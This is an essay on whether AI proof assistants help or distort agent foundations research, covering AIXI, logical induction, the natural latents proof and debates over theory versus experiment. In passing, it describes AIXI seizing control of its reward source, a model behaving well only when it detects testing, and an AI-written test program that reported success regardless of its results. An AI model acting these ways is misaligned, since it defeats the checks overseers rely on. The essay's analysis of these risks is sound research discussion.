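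Or she can hide the confusion in an undefined symbol. Her theory might have an agent add up the effects of its actions on the outside world, plus an extra term for their effects on its own hardware, without ever explaining how to calculate that term. A proof assistant won't necessarily catch this. Lean will accept an unspecified function as a given and check theorems about it.

*Unbounded analysis* treats a paper being too easy to write as a warning sign of both mistakes. This was a sensible test when people wrote the proofs, because an easy paper usually meant that nothing difficult was left in the problem. Provers make it much less informative. A researcher who gets her theorem in an evening can't tell from the effort whether she removed the difficulty or the prover dealt with it. She would have to read the proof and look for a step that needed an idea. The page also suggests asking whether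 the original problem seems any less mysterious afterwards, and that test still works.

### AIXI, an optimal agent with no place in its world

The most famous idealized agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined around 2000. On each turn, AIXI chooses an action, and its environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward.

To choose an action, AIXI considers every computer program that might be producing its observations. It discards the programs that don't match what it has seen so far and gives each remaining program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting formalizes the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest total reward, averaged over the remaining programs using these weights and assuming it will keep choosing this way.

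By construction, no other way of choosing gets a higher weighted average reward than AIXI. No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an output. AIXI is also optimal only relative to the weights, which depend on the programming language used to measure program length. A perverse choice of language can give most of the weight to absurd worlds, and AIXI would then be useless even though it was still optimal by its own standard.

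AIXI is valuable to agent foundations because its faults can be stated exactly too. Hutter's definition separates the agent from its environment and lets only observations, rewards and actions pass between them. All the programs that AIXI considers are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. It can learn that anvils crush things, but it can't represent the fact that an anvil dropped on its own computer would stop it from choosing actions, because in every world it considers, its actions are chosen outside that world. *Unbounded analysis* reports that nobody knows how to repair this even with unlimited computing power. Once anything else can pass between the agent and its environment, we no longer have a complete definition of what the agent should do.

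AIXI would also try to seize control of whatever delivers its reward, since that is an effective way to get more. People had raised such worries before, but when a proposal for an AI system was vague, its defenders could always reply that they hadn't meant that. Hutter had defined AIXI exactly, which ruled out this reply. *Unbounded analysis* calls this a watershed for alignment theory.

The reward problem suggests more about real systems than the anvil problem does. It requires only an agent that is good at getting reward and can reach the source of it, so it would probably arise well beyond AIXI. The anvil problem depends on the wall between agent and environment, and nobody builds such a wall into a language model. A model trained on human writing can explain what would happen to it if someone smashed its servers. AIXI showed that the standard theory of rational agents had left out the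 agent's place in the world, but that doesn't imply that trained systems would be confused about anvils.

### Logical induction and beliefs about unproved mathematics

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If a statement follows from the axioms, its probability has to be 1, even if nobody will find the proof for a century. Yet someone who has not calculated a particular distant digit of π can sensibly think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda Soares and Fallenstein wrote for MIRI, has a section on this problem, which is called logical uncertainty.

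Scott Garrabrant, Soares, Benson-Tilsen and others proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat beliefs as market prices. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 percent. Prices can change every day, while a separate process slowly lists theorems as it proves them. Traders are strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The prices count as good beliefs if no trader can exploit them.

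For example, suppose a simple program can generate an endless list of theorems, and the market keeps charging 60 cents for each. A trader buys one share, waits for the proof, collects its dollar and buys another. It never has more than 60 cents at stake, and it makes 40 cents every time, so its winnings have no limit and the prices fail the test. To pass, the market must eventually charge nearly a dollar for such statements as soon as the program can generate them, even if the proofs take far longer to arrive.

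Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that no fast trader can exploit, though it is far too slow to use. It wasn't obvious that any such algorithm existed. Each day it simulates a growing collection of traders and looks for prices at which all of them together can gain almost nothing. A theorem from topology guarantees that such prices exist, because traders are defined so that they can't react to tiny price changes with sudden jumps.

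The definition also implies that prices converge and that their limits obey the laws of probability. If no fast trader can find a pattern in certain distant digits of π, the price of a bet on 7 approaches 10 cents. The market also comes to trust its own future prices, in roughly the sense that its current price for a statement, conditional on the later price being at least 70 cents, is at least about 70 cents. This partly meets the challenge to show how probabilities could help with self-trust, since Löb's theorem doesn't rule out growing confidence. Still, trusting one's later beliefs about mathematics is much easier than trusting a rewritten successor that will act in the world.

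The guarantees also concern only the long run. If someone replaced the prices on the first million days with nonsense, the result would still satisfy the definition, because a trader can make only a limited amount of money from a million days of mistakes. So the theorem doesn't guarantee how good the beliefs are at any particular time. It also doesn't specify how an agent should act. If the agent can work out that it will turn left, the market will price "I turn right" at almost nothing, and beliefs conditional on something that unlikely can be more or less arbitrary.

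### Which theorems carry over

Nobody will ever deploy AIXI or the logical induction algorithm. What people could learn from theorems about them about the systems they will deploy depends a good deal on each theorem's logical form.

Impossibility theorems apply most widely, because they cover every system that meets their assumptions, however people built it. For example, no predictor can correctly work out, for every program, whether it will turn left or right. Someone can always write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor gives an answer for this program, the answer is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so it also applies to a language model, however much people train it.

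But this is less useful than it sounds. The predictor might be right about every program that anyone cares about. The assumptions may also fail, for example if the contrary program can't access the predictor or has no time to run it. Löb's theorem obstructs only agents that require a proof before they trust a successor, and no language model decides anything that way. A model that relies on experience and rough judgement may have a similar difficulty, but showing this would require a different argument.

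The theorem that FairBot cooperates with FairBot is of a different kind, because it shows that a program with a certain property exists but doesn't show anything about programs that work differently. Possibility theorems like this are most useful when someone thinks the thing can't be done. Poe believed he could prove mathematically that no machine plays chess, and Shannon's program refuted him without showing anything about how Deep Blue would play. Logical induction similarly refutes the claim that no algorithm could have sensible beliefs about unproved mathematics. One example is enough to refute such a claim, so if a prover then finds nine more algorithms with the same property, they are useful only if they are faster or simpler.

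Theorems can also establish what follows from a definition. The self-trust result holds for every market that no fast trader can exploit, not just the one that Garrabrant and colleagues built, so it would also hold for a trained system that met this definition. But the definition constrains only long-run behavior, so no finite record of a system's beliefs, however long, could show whether the system meets it. Somebody would first have to find a version with limits on time and error.

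One commenter on MIRI's post raised a more general worry: two agents with unlimited computing power cannot fully reason about each other, since each would need to be more powerful than the other, so researchers who assume such agents can expect paradoxes that no physical agent will ever face. Researchers can check whether a result depends on that assumption by trying to prove it again for agents with limited resources. If the result no longer holds, it was probably a product of the assumption. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* showed that programs that read each other's code can still cooperate when their resources are limited.

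A definition can help even if nobody ever applies a theorem about it. Soares's example is probability theory. Hardly anyone tries to build a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but an engineer who knows the theory knows to check whether a system gives some hypothesis a probability of exactly zero. Updating on evidence multiplies that probability, so it stays zero and the system can never learn that the hypothesis is true. AIXI similarly helped researchers notice the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment. This may be the most important benefit of work on idealized agents, and provers contribute least to it.

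Soares supports his method with past successes such as Turing's theory of computation, Kolmogorov's foundations for probability and Shannon's work on chess. But he chose these examples because they succeeded. He doesn't count the formal theories that people developed before a technology existed and that turned out to be useless, which are harder to remember. So his examples show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

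### Working on what is tractable

Provers favour tractable questions, and Wentworth's critics think there are good reasons to work on them. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability. Suppose that answering a hard question would be worth 100, but a researcher has a one in a thousand chance of answering it. Her attempt is worth 0.1 on average. If she has an even chance of answering an easier question whose answer is worth 1, that attempt is worth 0.5 on average, so she should work on the easier question.

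This reply is right only if the easier question is worth answering. Wentworth thinks most easy questions are worth approximately nothing for humanity's survival. If so, it doesn't matter how likely a researcher is to answer them. The disagreement is therefore about the value of partial answers, which for idealized agents depends on whether the simplified problem still contains the original confusion. AIXI does contain it, since its faults taught people what they had left out, but yet another variation on a game between two programs may not.

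The same reviewer cited the researcher Leo Gao's observation that most work in many fields is bad, often predictably so, and that a few people do good work anyway. A field can therefore make progress even if most of its theorems are forgettable. This is reassuring about AI provers only if the good work remains easy to find.

Another reviewer was more sympathetic to Wentworth but doubted that researchers have to aim directly at the big problem. People with well-developed curiosity and taste can do great work by following them, and it may be better to think of the field as seeking deep scientific understanding than as trying to solve one given problem. This is probably the best case for letting theorists prove whatever interests them. But it relies heavily on taste, which people used to develop partly by struggling with proofs.

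Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize the ILIAD conference that Wentworth praised, called the blanket dismissal of mainstream safety research unfair and uninformed. He considers mathematical work on alignment neglected, tractable and potentially crucial. But he admits that it may come too late or fail to produce results while more ordinary approaches succeed, and he expects any success to come through contact with fairly mundane practical work.

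One researcher replied that mainstream work is valuable but already has many more people, so an additional person can contribute more to theory. Provers weaken that argument for the theorems they can prove. If anyone with a subscription can get such a result in an evening, it hardly matters that few people work in the field, and an additional researcher will contribute more by finding a new definition.

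## The case that provers help researchers find better questions

Researchers usually find a good definition by writing down a candidate, working out what follows from it, and fixing the problems they discover. Barasz and colleagues arrived at FairBot and then PrudentBot in this way, each time correcting a weakness in an earlier program. If people find definitions partly by proving things about them, AI provers also speed up the search for definitions, which the streetlight argument assumes they don't affect.

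### Proofs as tests of definitions

An agent foundations researcher made a similar argument in an online comment in 2024, after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, an AI system that had proved Mathematical Olympiad problems in Lean. The researcher granted that much of the field's work is a search for the right formalizations, but called getting proofs "a critical arc in the loop" and argued that good enough provers might therefore make the difference between success and failure. The researcher added that provers would become more useful as AI became more dangerous, which is when safety research most needs the help. The comment recommended a hypothetical project that would keep its methods private, and the researcher did not consider Google's parent company a responsible actor.

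Suppose a researcher wants to define what it means for an agent to trust its successor. She writes down a definition and conjectures that an agent with this kind of trust will never approve a successor with different goals. A prover might refute the conjecture by constructing an agent that fits the definition and approves any successor. Or it might prove that no agent fits the definition. Either way, she learns what to change. If the conjecture holds, she tries a harder one, and after enough conjectures hold, she has some reason to keep the definition.

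Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher tests ten candidate definitions, each taking 30 hours of thought and 100 hours of proving. She needs 1,300 hours. If a prover reduces the 100 hours to 5, she needs only 350. Or she can spend the same 1,300 hours testing 37 candidates, including some that looked too unlikely to be worth 100 hours of proving.

This changes the earlier comparison between a clean question and a messy one, which assumed that provers did nothing to shorten the 300 hours the researcher spent defining the messy question. Suppose that 200 of those hours actually went into proving things about definitions that failed. A prover that makes proofs 20 times faster cuts those 200 hours to 10, and the total for the messy question from 400 hours to 115. The clean question takes 30 hours. The messy one now takes slightly less than four times as long and is worth five times as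 much, so the researcher should stay with it. The messy question becomes the better choice when failed proof attempts make up a little over half of the defining time.

### How much a faster loop can gain

Someone replied to the 2024 comment that the argument works only until researchers are saturated with proof search and "the bottlenecks are entirely elsewhere". Computer engineers call the arithmetic behind this Amdahl's law. If proving takes 30 percent of research time, making it 20 times faster cuts that part to 1.5 percent of the original total. The other 70 percent takes as long as before, so research goes only about 1.4 times as fast. Even instantaneous proofs would raise this only to 1.43.

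The gain in the example with ten definitions was so large because proving took up 77 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the share in real research, and it probably varies a lot. A prover will greatly help a researcher who has a clear candidate definition and can't tell whether it works, but it won't help someone who has been confused about trust for a year until she has something to write down. Likewise, a prover would not have helped Bessis much before he thought of the definition behind his well-known proof.

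Another participant in the 2024 discussion expected AI to help with more of the research process, including coming up with ideas and reviewing the literature. The original commenter agreed that AI would help with reviewing the literature but was sceptical that it would help with ideas.

The calculation also assumes that checking a proof takes no time. Daniel Litt complained in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models in the first round of First Proof solved perhaps eight of the problems between them but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models may cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury the crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. If the researcher needs 40 hours to check each prose proof, her ten definitions take 750 hours instead of 350. A proof in Lean removes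 most of that checking time, and she can discard everything Lean rejects without reading it.

The loop has a more basic limit that Lean doesn't help with. It tests a definition only against conjectures that somebody thought of. If the researcher never wonders whether a successor might deceive the agent that approves it, her definition can pass every test and still leave out deception. A faster loop only gives her more chances to notice the omission herself.

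### Resolution's bet on theory

The largest effort in this kind of research is Resolution, the nonprofit that Gillen's team has joined. It launched in June 2026 as Sequent, with founders from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, of which $108 million is a base amount and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

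Resolution's founders argued when they launched it that theory "unlocks higher automation". Once AI systems do much of the research, people will mainly struggle to tell real progress from apparent progress. A lab that only runs experiments can check this only by experiment. Researchers who also have a theory can ask whether an idea follows from anything, and the founders consider a proof worth a thousand experiments. They plan to alternate between using theory to explain experiments and using experiments to test the theory, so that a false result has to pass both checks.

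Requiring a proof as well as an experiment could filter out many more wrong ideas. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that AI systems propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are right, and that experiments pass 90 percent of the right ideas and 10 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 9 right ideas and 99 wrong ones. If researchers then ask for a proof, and proofs filter equally well, about 8 right ideas and 10 wrong ones remain. The share of right ideas rises from about 8 percent to about 45 percent, but only if the two filters catch different mistakes. For example, an idea that fails only when an AI system detects that people are testing it will pass both filters if neither the theory nor the experiment allows for this.

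A theorem can also show researchers what to ask next. For debate between AI systems, a theorist might prove that systems behave safely when they play optimally. The founders point out that this is useless if training never reaches optimal play in practice, so they want people who study learning to work out which strategies training does reach. Here a theorem about idealized players leads to a question about trained systems, which is the opposite of drift. But someone has to take up that question, and it is much harder to state precisely than the theorem.

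The founders expect their theories and proofs to be toy ones, so experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof. They think choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI models certainly don't yet have the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove. They plan to gather people who have that judgement, let them direct the models, and collect data from which models might learn it. They are not confident that this will work in time, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on mistakes that are very hard to catch.

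Their funding plans could also cause some of the trouble Wentworth describes. They hope to raise at least ten times their initial target if they can show success in many parallel investigations, which gives them a reason to favour work that yields theorems.

Agent foundations is only one part of this. Besides Gillen, the team consists of Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Kaarel Hänni, and Scott Garrabrant, who helped develop logical induction. Its project on trust also covers legitimacy, and its project on concepts builds on earlier work called Condensation. Gillen is unsure how much AI will help the team. He also worried that Resolution's focus on automation might make AI more capable and leave less time for safety work, but his best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of existing capabilities. He adds that joining doesn't mean endorsing everything else Resolution does, so the team's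 presence there is weak evidence that it accepts the founders' argument.

### A false theorem about shared concepts

Before he joined, Gillen helped find a mistake in a theory of concepts developed by John Wentworth, who wrote the essay about the streetlight effect, and his collaborator David Lorell. What happened next is the best available test of the loop. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that have learned to make the same predictions but explain their observations with different internal variables, called latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are a function of the other's, so that it can translate between them.

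A natural latent is a latent that meets two conditions, at least approximately. For two newspaper reports of a football match, the result is a natural latent. Once you know the result, you learn nothing more about one report by reading the other. And once you have read either report, you learn nothing more about the result by reading the other.

The conditions let in some odd latents. Suppose somebody tossed a coin during the match and nobody reported it. The match result paired with the coin toss still meets both conditions, because neither report gives any information about the toss. But no reader can recover this latent from a report. Wentworth and Lorell call such latents stochastic, and call a latent deterministic if each report alone almost settles its value. Deterministic latents give much cleaner guarantees of translation. In the post that introduces *Natural Latents*, they explain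 that stochastic latents had required an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout an earlier paper of theirs.

In the exact case, one can always remove the coin toss and keep the result. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that when the conditions hold only approximately, if a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good. They offered $500 for a proof in April 2025, then spent most of the next four months working on it themselves. That August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected it to be the foundation for nearly all their later work on the subject.

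The proof relied on a step they had published separately, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. You discard the latent and draw a new one using only one report, choosing each value with its probability given that report. The new latent depends only on that report, so once you know it, the other report adds no information about the latent. The theorem was that the other report by itself would also predict the new latent nearly as well, with an error at most nine times as large as the original errors.

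Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the argument to learn the techniques and perhaps improve the bound. After about 20 hours, they found that this step was wrong. They had found a counterexample in numerical tests but first took it for a rounding error. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and also dismissed them as rounding errors.

The mistake is easy to make. The proof shrank all the errors until they were tiny, then used an approximation for tiny errors. But that approximation works only when the ratio of the two probabilities being compared is close to 1. If they are 0.4 and 0.1, dividing both by 1,000 gives 0.0004 and 0.0001, which hardly differ, but one is still four times the other. The group soon found examples in which the error grew without limit, so no other constant could replace the nine.

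### What they did after the refutation

Wentworth and Lorell posted their reactions as they went along, and soon gave a probability of more than 80 percent that this was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They then asked whether they had been measuring errors correctly, which they said made them spell out what they wanted from a measure more explicitly than before. They proposed a more general conjecture, and Lorell refuted its broadest version numerically. After an evening of back and forth with a language model, they had a proof of a narrower version. This process, which began with a refutation, is the loop that the 2024 comment described.

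At the end of October, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) repaired the step by replacing the original theorem's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. The KL divergence measures how much a forecaster loses by relying on a model instead of the true probabilities. The JS divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. Under the JS divergence, the new latent's errors are at most five times the sum of the old errors. Unlike the original theorem, the result also covers the condition that the latent accounts for everything the two reports have in common.

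KL divergence and JS divergence treat rare events very differently. Suppose something happens 1 percent of the time and a model gives it a probability of one in a million. If the model gives it one in a trillion instead, the KL divergence becomes about 2.7 times as large, while the JS divergence barely changes. Anyone who wants to know how badly a confident model can go wrong would probably prefer KL divergence.

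The repaired step was true but only partly served its purpose. Lorell called the new measure "somewhat ad-hoc by comparison" and wasn't sure whether the theory should adopt it. A commenter defended the old measure, KL divergence, arguing that minds should prefer concepts that let them predict well and that KL divergence measures what they lose when they don't. The repair also covered only one step of the larger proof, whose other steps used the old measure. Wentworth and Lorell had wanted a theorem about one quantity but got only part of it, for a different quantity, because that was what they could prove. Everybody was open about this, and no AI prover had led them to it, so the pull toward provable variants is evidently strong even without one.

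AI played a small part in this. One commenter asked Claude to write a program to search for counterexamples to the repaired theorem, and the program found none. But the commenter had not read the code, and its first version ends by printing that all the examples verify the theorem, regardless of the test results.

### What a stronger prover changed

Gillen and Harwood kept looking for a proof with the original measure, but reported in January, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), that they had not found one. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, which suggested that the conjecture was true. They guessed that an automated prover might settle the conjecture in a year or two.

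Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell announced a proof of the full conjecture, with KL divergence, after about a month of experiments in which language models wrote and proved formal statements in Lean. Another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, and the proof also established that version, so the statement is very probably the intended one. The machine check mattered a great deal. Someone else had spent weeks trying to get a similar result from Anthropic's Fable. The model found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and this person eventually gave up because they couldn't tell how much of it was sound.

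This is strong evidence that provers can pull research toward the intended question. The researchers had a partial result about a measure they weren't sure they wanted. Using a prover, they then got the theorem they had originally asked for and no longer had to change the measure to get a proof.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, though. Lorell's proof guarantees a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the total error of the stochastic one. Gillen and Harwood had pointed out that a latent that never changes is always available, and its only error is the information the two observations share. For two yes-or-no observations, this is at most about 0.69 in their units, so the guarantee improves on the constant latent only if the stochastic latent's total error is less than about 0.0004. Contributors have since reduced the multiplier to 698, with Fable's help, and then to 96, which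 raises the threshold to about 0.007. If the true multiplier is near 2, as Lorell expects, the guarantee would be an improvement up to a total error of about 0.35.

The proof also hasn't explained much so far. Lorell didn't try to write it out in prose and hopes for a simpler one. One participant in the discussion thinks a proof with a nearly optimal constant would reveal much more about the structure of the problem than a loose one, which is a reason to keep lowering the constant. Another promised to spend as long as it takes to understand such a proof if somebody finds one.

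The discussion also contains a small example of a prover improving a question. One participant disliked the theorem because it adds different kinds of error together, and wanted a version in which the deterministic latent accounts for at least as much of what the observations share as the stochastic one does, and is only moderately worse in other respects. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. The two observations are a fair coin toss and a slightly unreliable copy of it, and the stochastic latent reveals the toss 1 percent of the time and is otherwise blank. A latent that is always blank misses the requirement by that 1 percent, and every other deterministic latent has at least 100 times the stochastic one's remaining error. The model also wrote that relaxing the requirement even slightly removes the problem. The participant agreed that the original version was false and was already looking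 at a weaker one.

The same discussion has some signs of drift. Somebody opened a prediction market on how low the constant would get by the end of September. One participant found it funny to have used so many tokens on a problem that didn't seem particularly important for the wider theory, but said it had been a fun challenge and had taken little of their own time. That makes the drift less harmful than the earlier calculation suggests, because a researcher can leave a model running on a minor question and still spend the day on a major one.

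## The case that experiments matter more than theorems

Some critics of agent foundations would not much care whether AI provers pull the field toward easier questions. They already thought the field was too remote from real AI systems when people wrote all the proofs, so they would expect faster proofs to produce more results that nobody needed. A funder carried out the most thorough examination behind this view ten years ago.

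### What a funder's reviewers thought in 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, the funder behind Resolution) was deciding how much money to give MIRI, and asked it for five of its best recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. MIRI had written up four of the five, and Open Philanthropy sent each of those to two of its technical advisers. The advisers were Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano (who had co-written the FairBot paper), and Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic). Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers, and the program officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

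Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers as saying that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced the whole set in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 instead of $1.5 million a year for two years, and MIRI announced the grant as its largest so far. Open Philanthropy was unsure of its verdict because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could be very valuable, especially since traditional funders were likely to give less to MIRI's work than to most other research Open Philanthropy might support.

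The advisers also generally didn't think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making advanced AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years remain, but developers now build all the leading AI systems with deep learning.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that impressive research can have doubtful relevance. In one of the papers, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used the proof assistant HOL to reason about a chain of programs, each of which checks proofs about the next. The chain could be any length, but longer chains needed stronger assumptions about infinite sets. An outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to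 start such a project. One adviser called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The adviser expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it was useful. An AI prover would have made the paper much easier to write, but would not have answered that objection.

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build. But he argued that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates something that doesn't work. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first,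 but so far it hasn't.

The review was less reliable about MIRI's ability. Two of the papers on logical uncertainty described different kinds of good reasoning, and the obvious methods for achieving them conflicted. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that neither paper alone was likely to impress outside reviewers, giving one a 20 percent chance and the other 8 percent. Work on combining the two led to logical induction. A leading machine learning researcher then gave that result a very favourable review, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given its advisers' opinions on balance, that the research was valuable for safety.

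### A finished theory might not apply

In 2017, Dewey published his own assessment of what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call the approach one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the existing decision theories were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI system if they can't explain what it is doing well enough to be confident in it. But he doubted that this kind of theory would provide such an explanation. He had found no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. He thought it might be possible to describe a neural network as an approximation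 to AIXI's ideal way of making predictions without learning anything useful about how the network works or might fail.

Dewey put the chance that such theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 20 percent, assuming the theory became highly mature and researchers did little other safety work. He lowered this to about 10 percent because other work looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. These are rough guesses, and Dewey expected parts of his assessment to be wrong.

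Dewey's estimate matters here because it already assumes that the theorists succeed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that provers raise agent foundations researchers' chance of completing their theory from 10 percent to 50 percent. On Dewey's estimate, the chance that they complete it and it helps rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. That is a big improvement, but even perfect provers could not raise it above 10 percent, because that is the chance that a completed theory helps. To raise that chance, somebody would have to show that the theory applies to the systems people build.

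Soares replied to Dewey with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. The decision looked small, but it remains a major source of security flaws. Soares feared that people would make similar mistakes early in the design of advanced AI, and thought better basic theory would help them avoid some. A sceptic could answer that programmers learned how bad the choice was by running C programs. But they had decades to learn it, and no single failure was fatal.

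### The argument from measurement

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the sceptics' case more bluntly in 2023. He wrote that basically all progress in deep learning had been empirical, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and he expected alignment to go the same way. He was very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory would help, and he was also sceptical of Christiano, who had by then turned to his own mathematical project.

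The argument starts from how developers make language models. They train a model until it scores well, without writing rules for how it decides or designing it to satisfy a definition of trust. So a theorist who proves something about every agent that trusts its successor in some exact sense has no easy way to tell whether a language model is one of those agents.

But people can observe what the model does. To study whether AI systems should let others read their code, a researcher could have pairs of language models negotiate, show them each other's instructions in half of the runs, and count how often they keep their agreements. The experiment is crude, and instructions aren't code, but it might show that the models keep fewer agreements when they can see each other's instructions, which she could not have learned from a proof about FairBot.

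Measurement can also correct a mistaken idea about a system, even when the proofs based on that idea are flawless. One of the 2016 advisers gave double Q-learning as an example of the research they would rather see. In ordinary Q-learning, a popular method of training a program by reward, the program estimates how much each available action is worth and values its situation by the highest estimate. Suppose it has ten actions, all really worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is almost certain to be too high, so the program values its situation at 1. Double Q-learning, a newer method, keeps two sets of estimates with separate errors, and uses one set to choose the action and the other to value it. On average the chosen action then gets its true value, 0. When researchers tried this in modern systems, performance improved.

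Anyone can work out this error on paper, so the adviser's objection leaves room for mathematics. The adviser wanted it to be about methods people use, because they can then run the corrected method and see whether it does better.

Researchers who train models still hold this view. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) attacks much practical alignment research, and a commenter named Sam defends that research in the discussion under the essay. Sam leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check unaided. Sam thinks that practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real, and that people overrate their ability to recognize progress by argument alone. Sam also defends studying simple methods before clever ones. If debate between AI systems seems to work, researchers need to know whether the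 debate is helping or whether the human ratings they used along the way would have worked as well alone.

### What measurements can miss

Suppose a researcher runs 3,000 negotiations between two models and sees no broken agreements. If the true rate of broken agreements were 1 in 1,000, she would have only about a 5 percent chance of seeing none, so she can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But at a million negotiations a day, a rate just below that would still mean nearly a thousand broken agreements daily. Her result also covers only negotiations like the ones she ran. If a later model can recognize a test and behaves well only during tests, three million clean runs would be no more reassuring than 3,000.

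Dewey accepted that some failures won't appear in weaker systems. But he thought it more likely that at least some informative failures would come early, and that researchers looking for them would notice. If those failures pointed to a gap in basic theory, people could work on the theory then. This is reasonable if there is enough time between the warning and the disaster. But theory takes a long time to develop, and that might be the best argument for having provers ready.

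Aschenbrenner's comparison with deep learning is weakest at the same point. Hacks worked there because researchers could quickly see whether a change improved a model's score. But he also argued that people won't be able to judge the work of systems much more capable than they are, so methods that rely on human ratings will predictably fail. If so, researchers will also lack a trustworthy score for judging which hacks work. Ngo makes a similar reply to Sam, who hopes each generation of AI systems can help make the next one safe. Ngo argues that developers have no solid signal of how close a system is to taking control, so they can go on believing the plan is working until it fails.

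Experimenters can also drift toward easy problems. Wentworth aimed his complaint about the streetlight mostly at people outside theory, and Aschenbrenner thought many alignment researchers were working on techniques that might succeed now but would predictably fail on superhuman systems. A commenter under Ngo's essay describes how this can happen in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. The commenter says small grants and short training programs lead junior researchers to start building things on the third day, when they might do better to spend six weeks reading about why anyone wanted the work. AI systems that write code make such experiments easier to run, just as provers make theorems easier to prove. Unlike theorems, the experimental results may also go out of date when the next model appears.

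### Ngo's charge against practical alignment research

Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, makes a more serious complaint. He argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more capable while believing, or claiming, that they were making it safer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano and others developed the method as a step toward supervising more capable systems. OpenAI's raters then preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. Ngo accepts that this comparison may make the small model look better than it was, because it had been trained to match the raters' preferences. The method became part of ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI.

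Christiano disputes how much the method mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo also openly relies on his own reading of people's motives. He isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he is more confident that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power. Christiano and Amodei, two of the four advisers who assessed MIRI in 2016, are central to Ngo's account.

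Sam finds many of Ngo's examples convincing but thinks progress on alignment will almost inevitably make AI more commercially valuable too, since many of the faults customers notice are alignment faults. Sam wants Ngo to count the benefits as well. Ngo answers that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

The charge that safety research speeds up AI development is a problem for anyone who judges that research by whether it helps with today's systems, because companies can usually sell that help. But it does little to support the case for theorems. FairBot probably hasn't sped up AI development, and that is mainly because nobody can use it to build anything.

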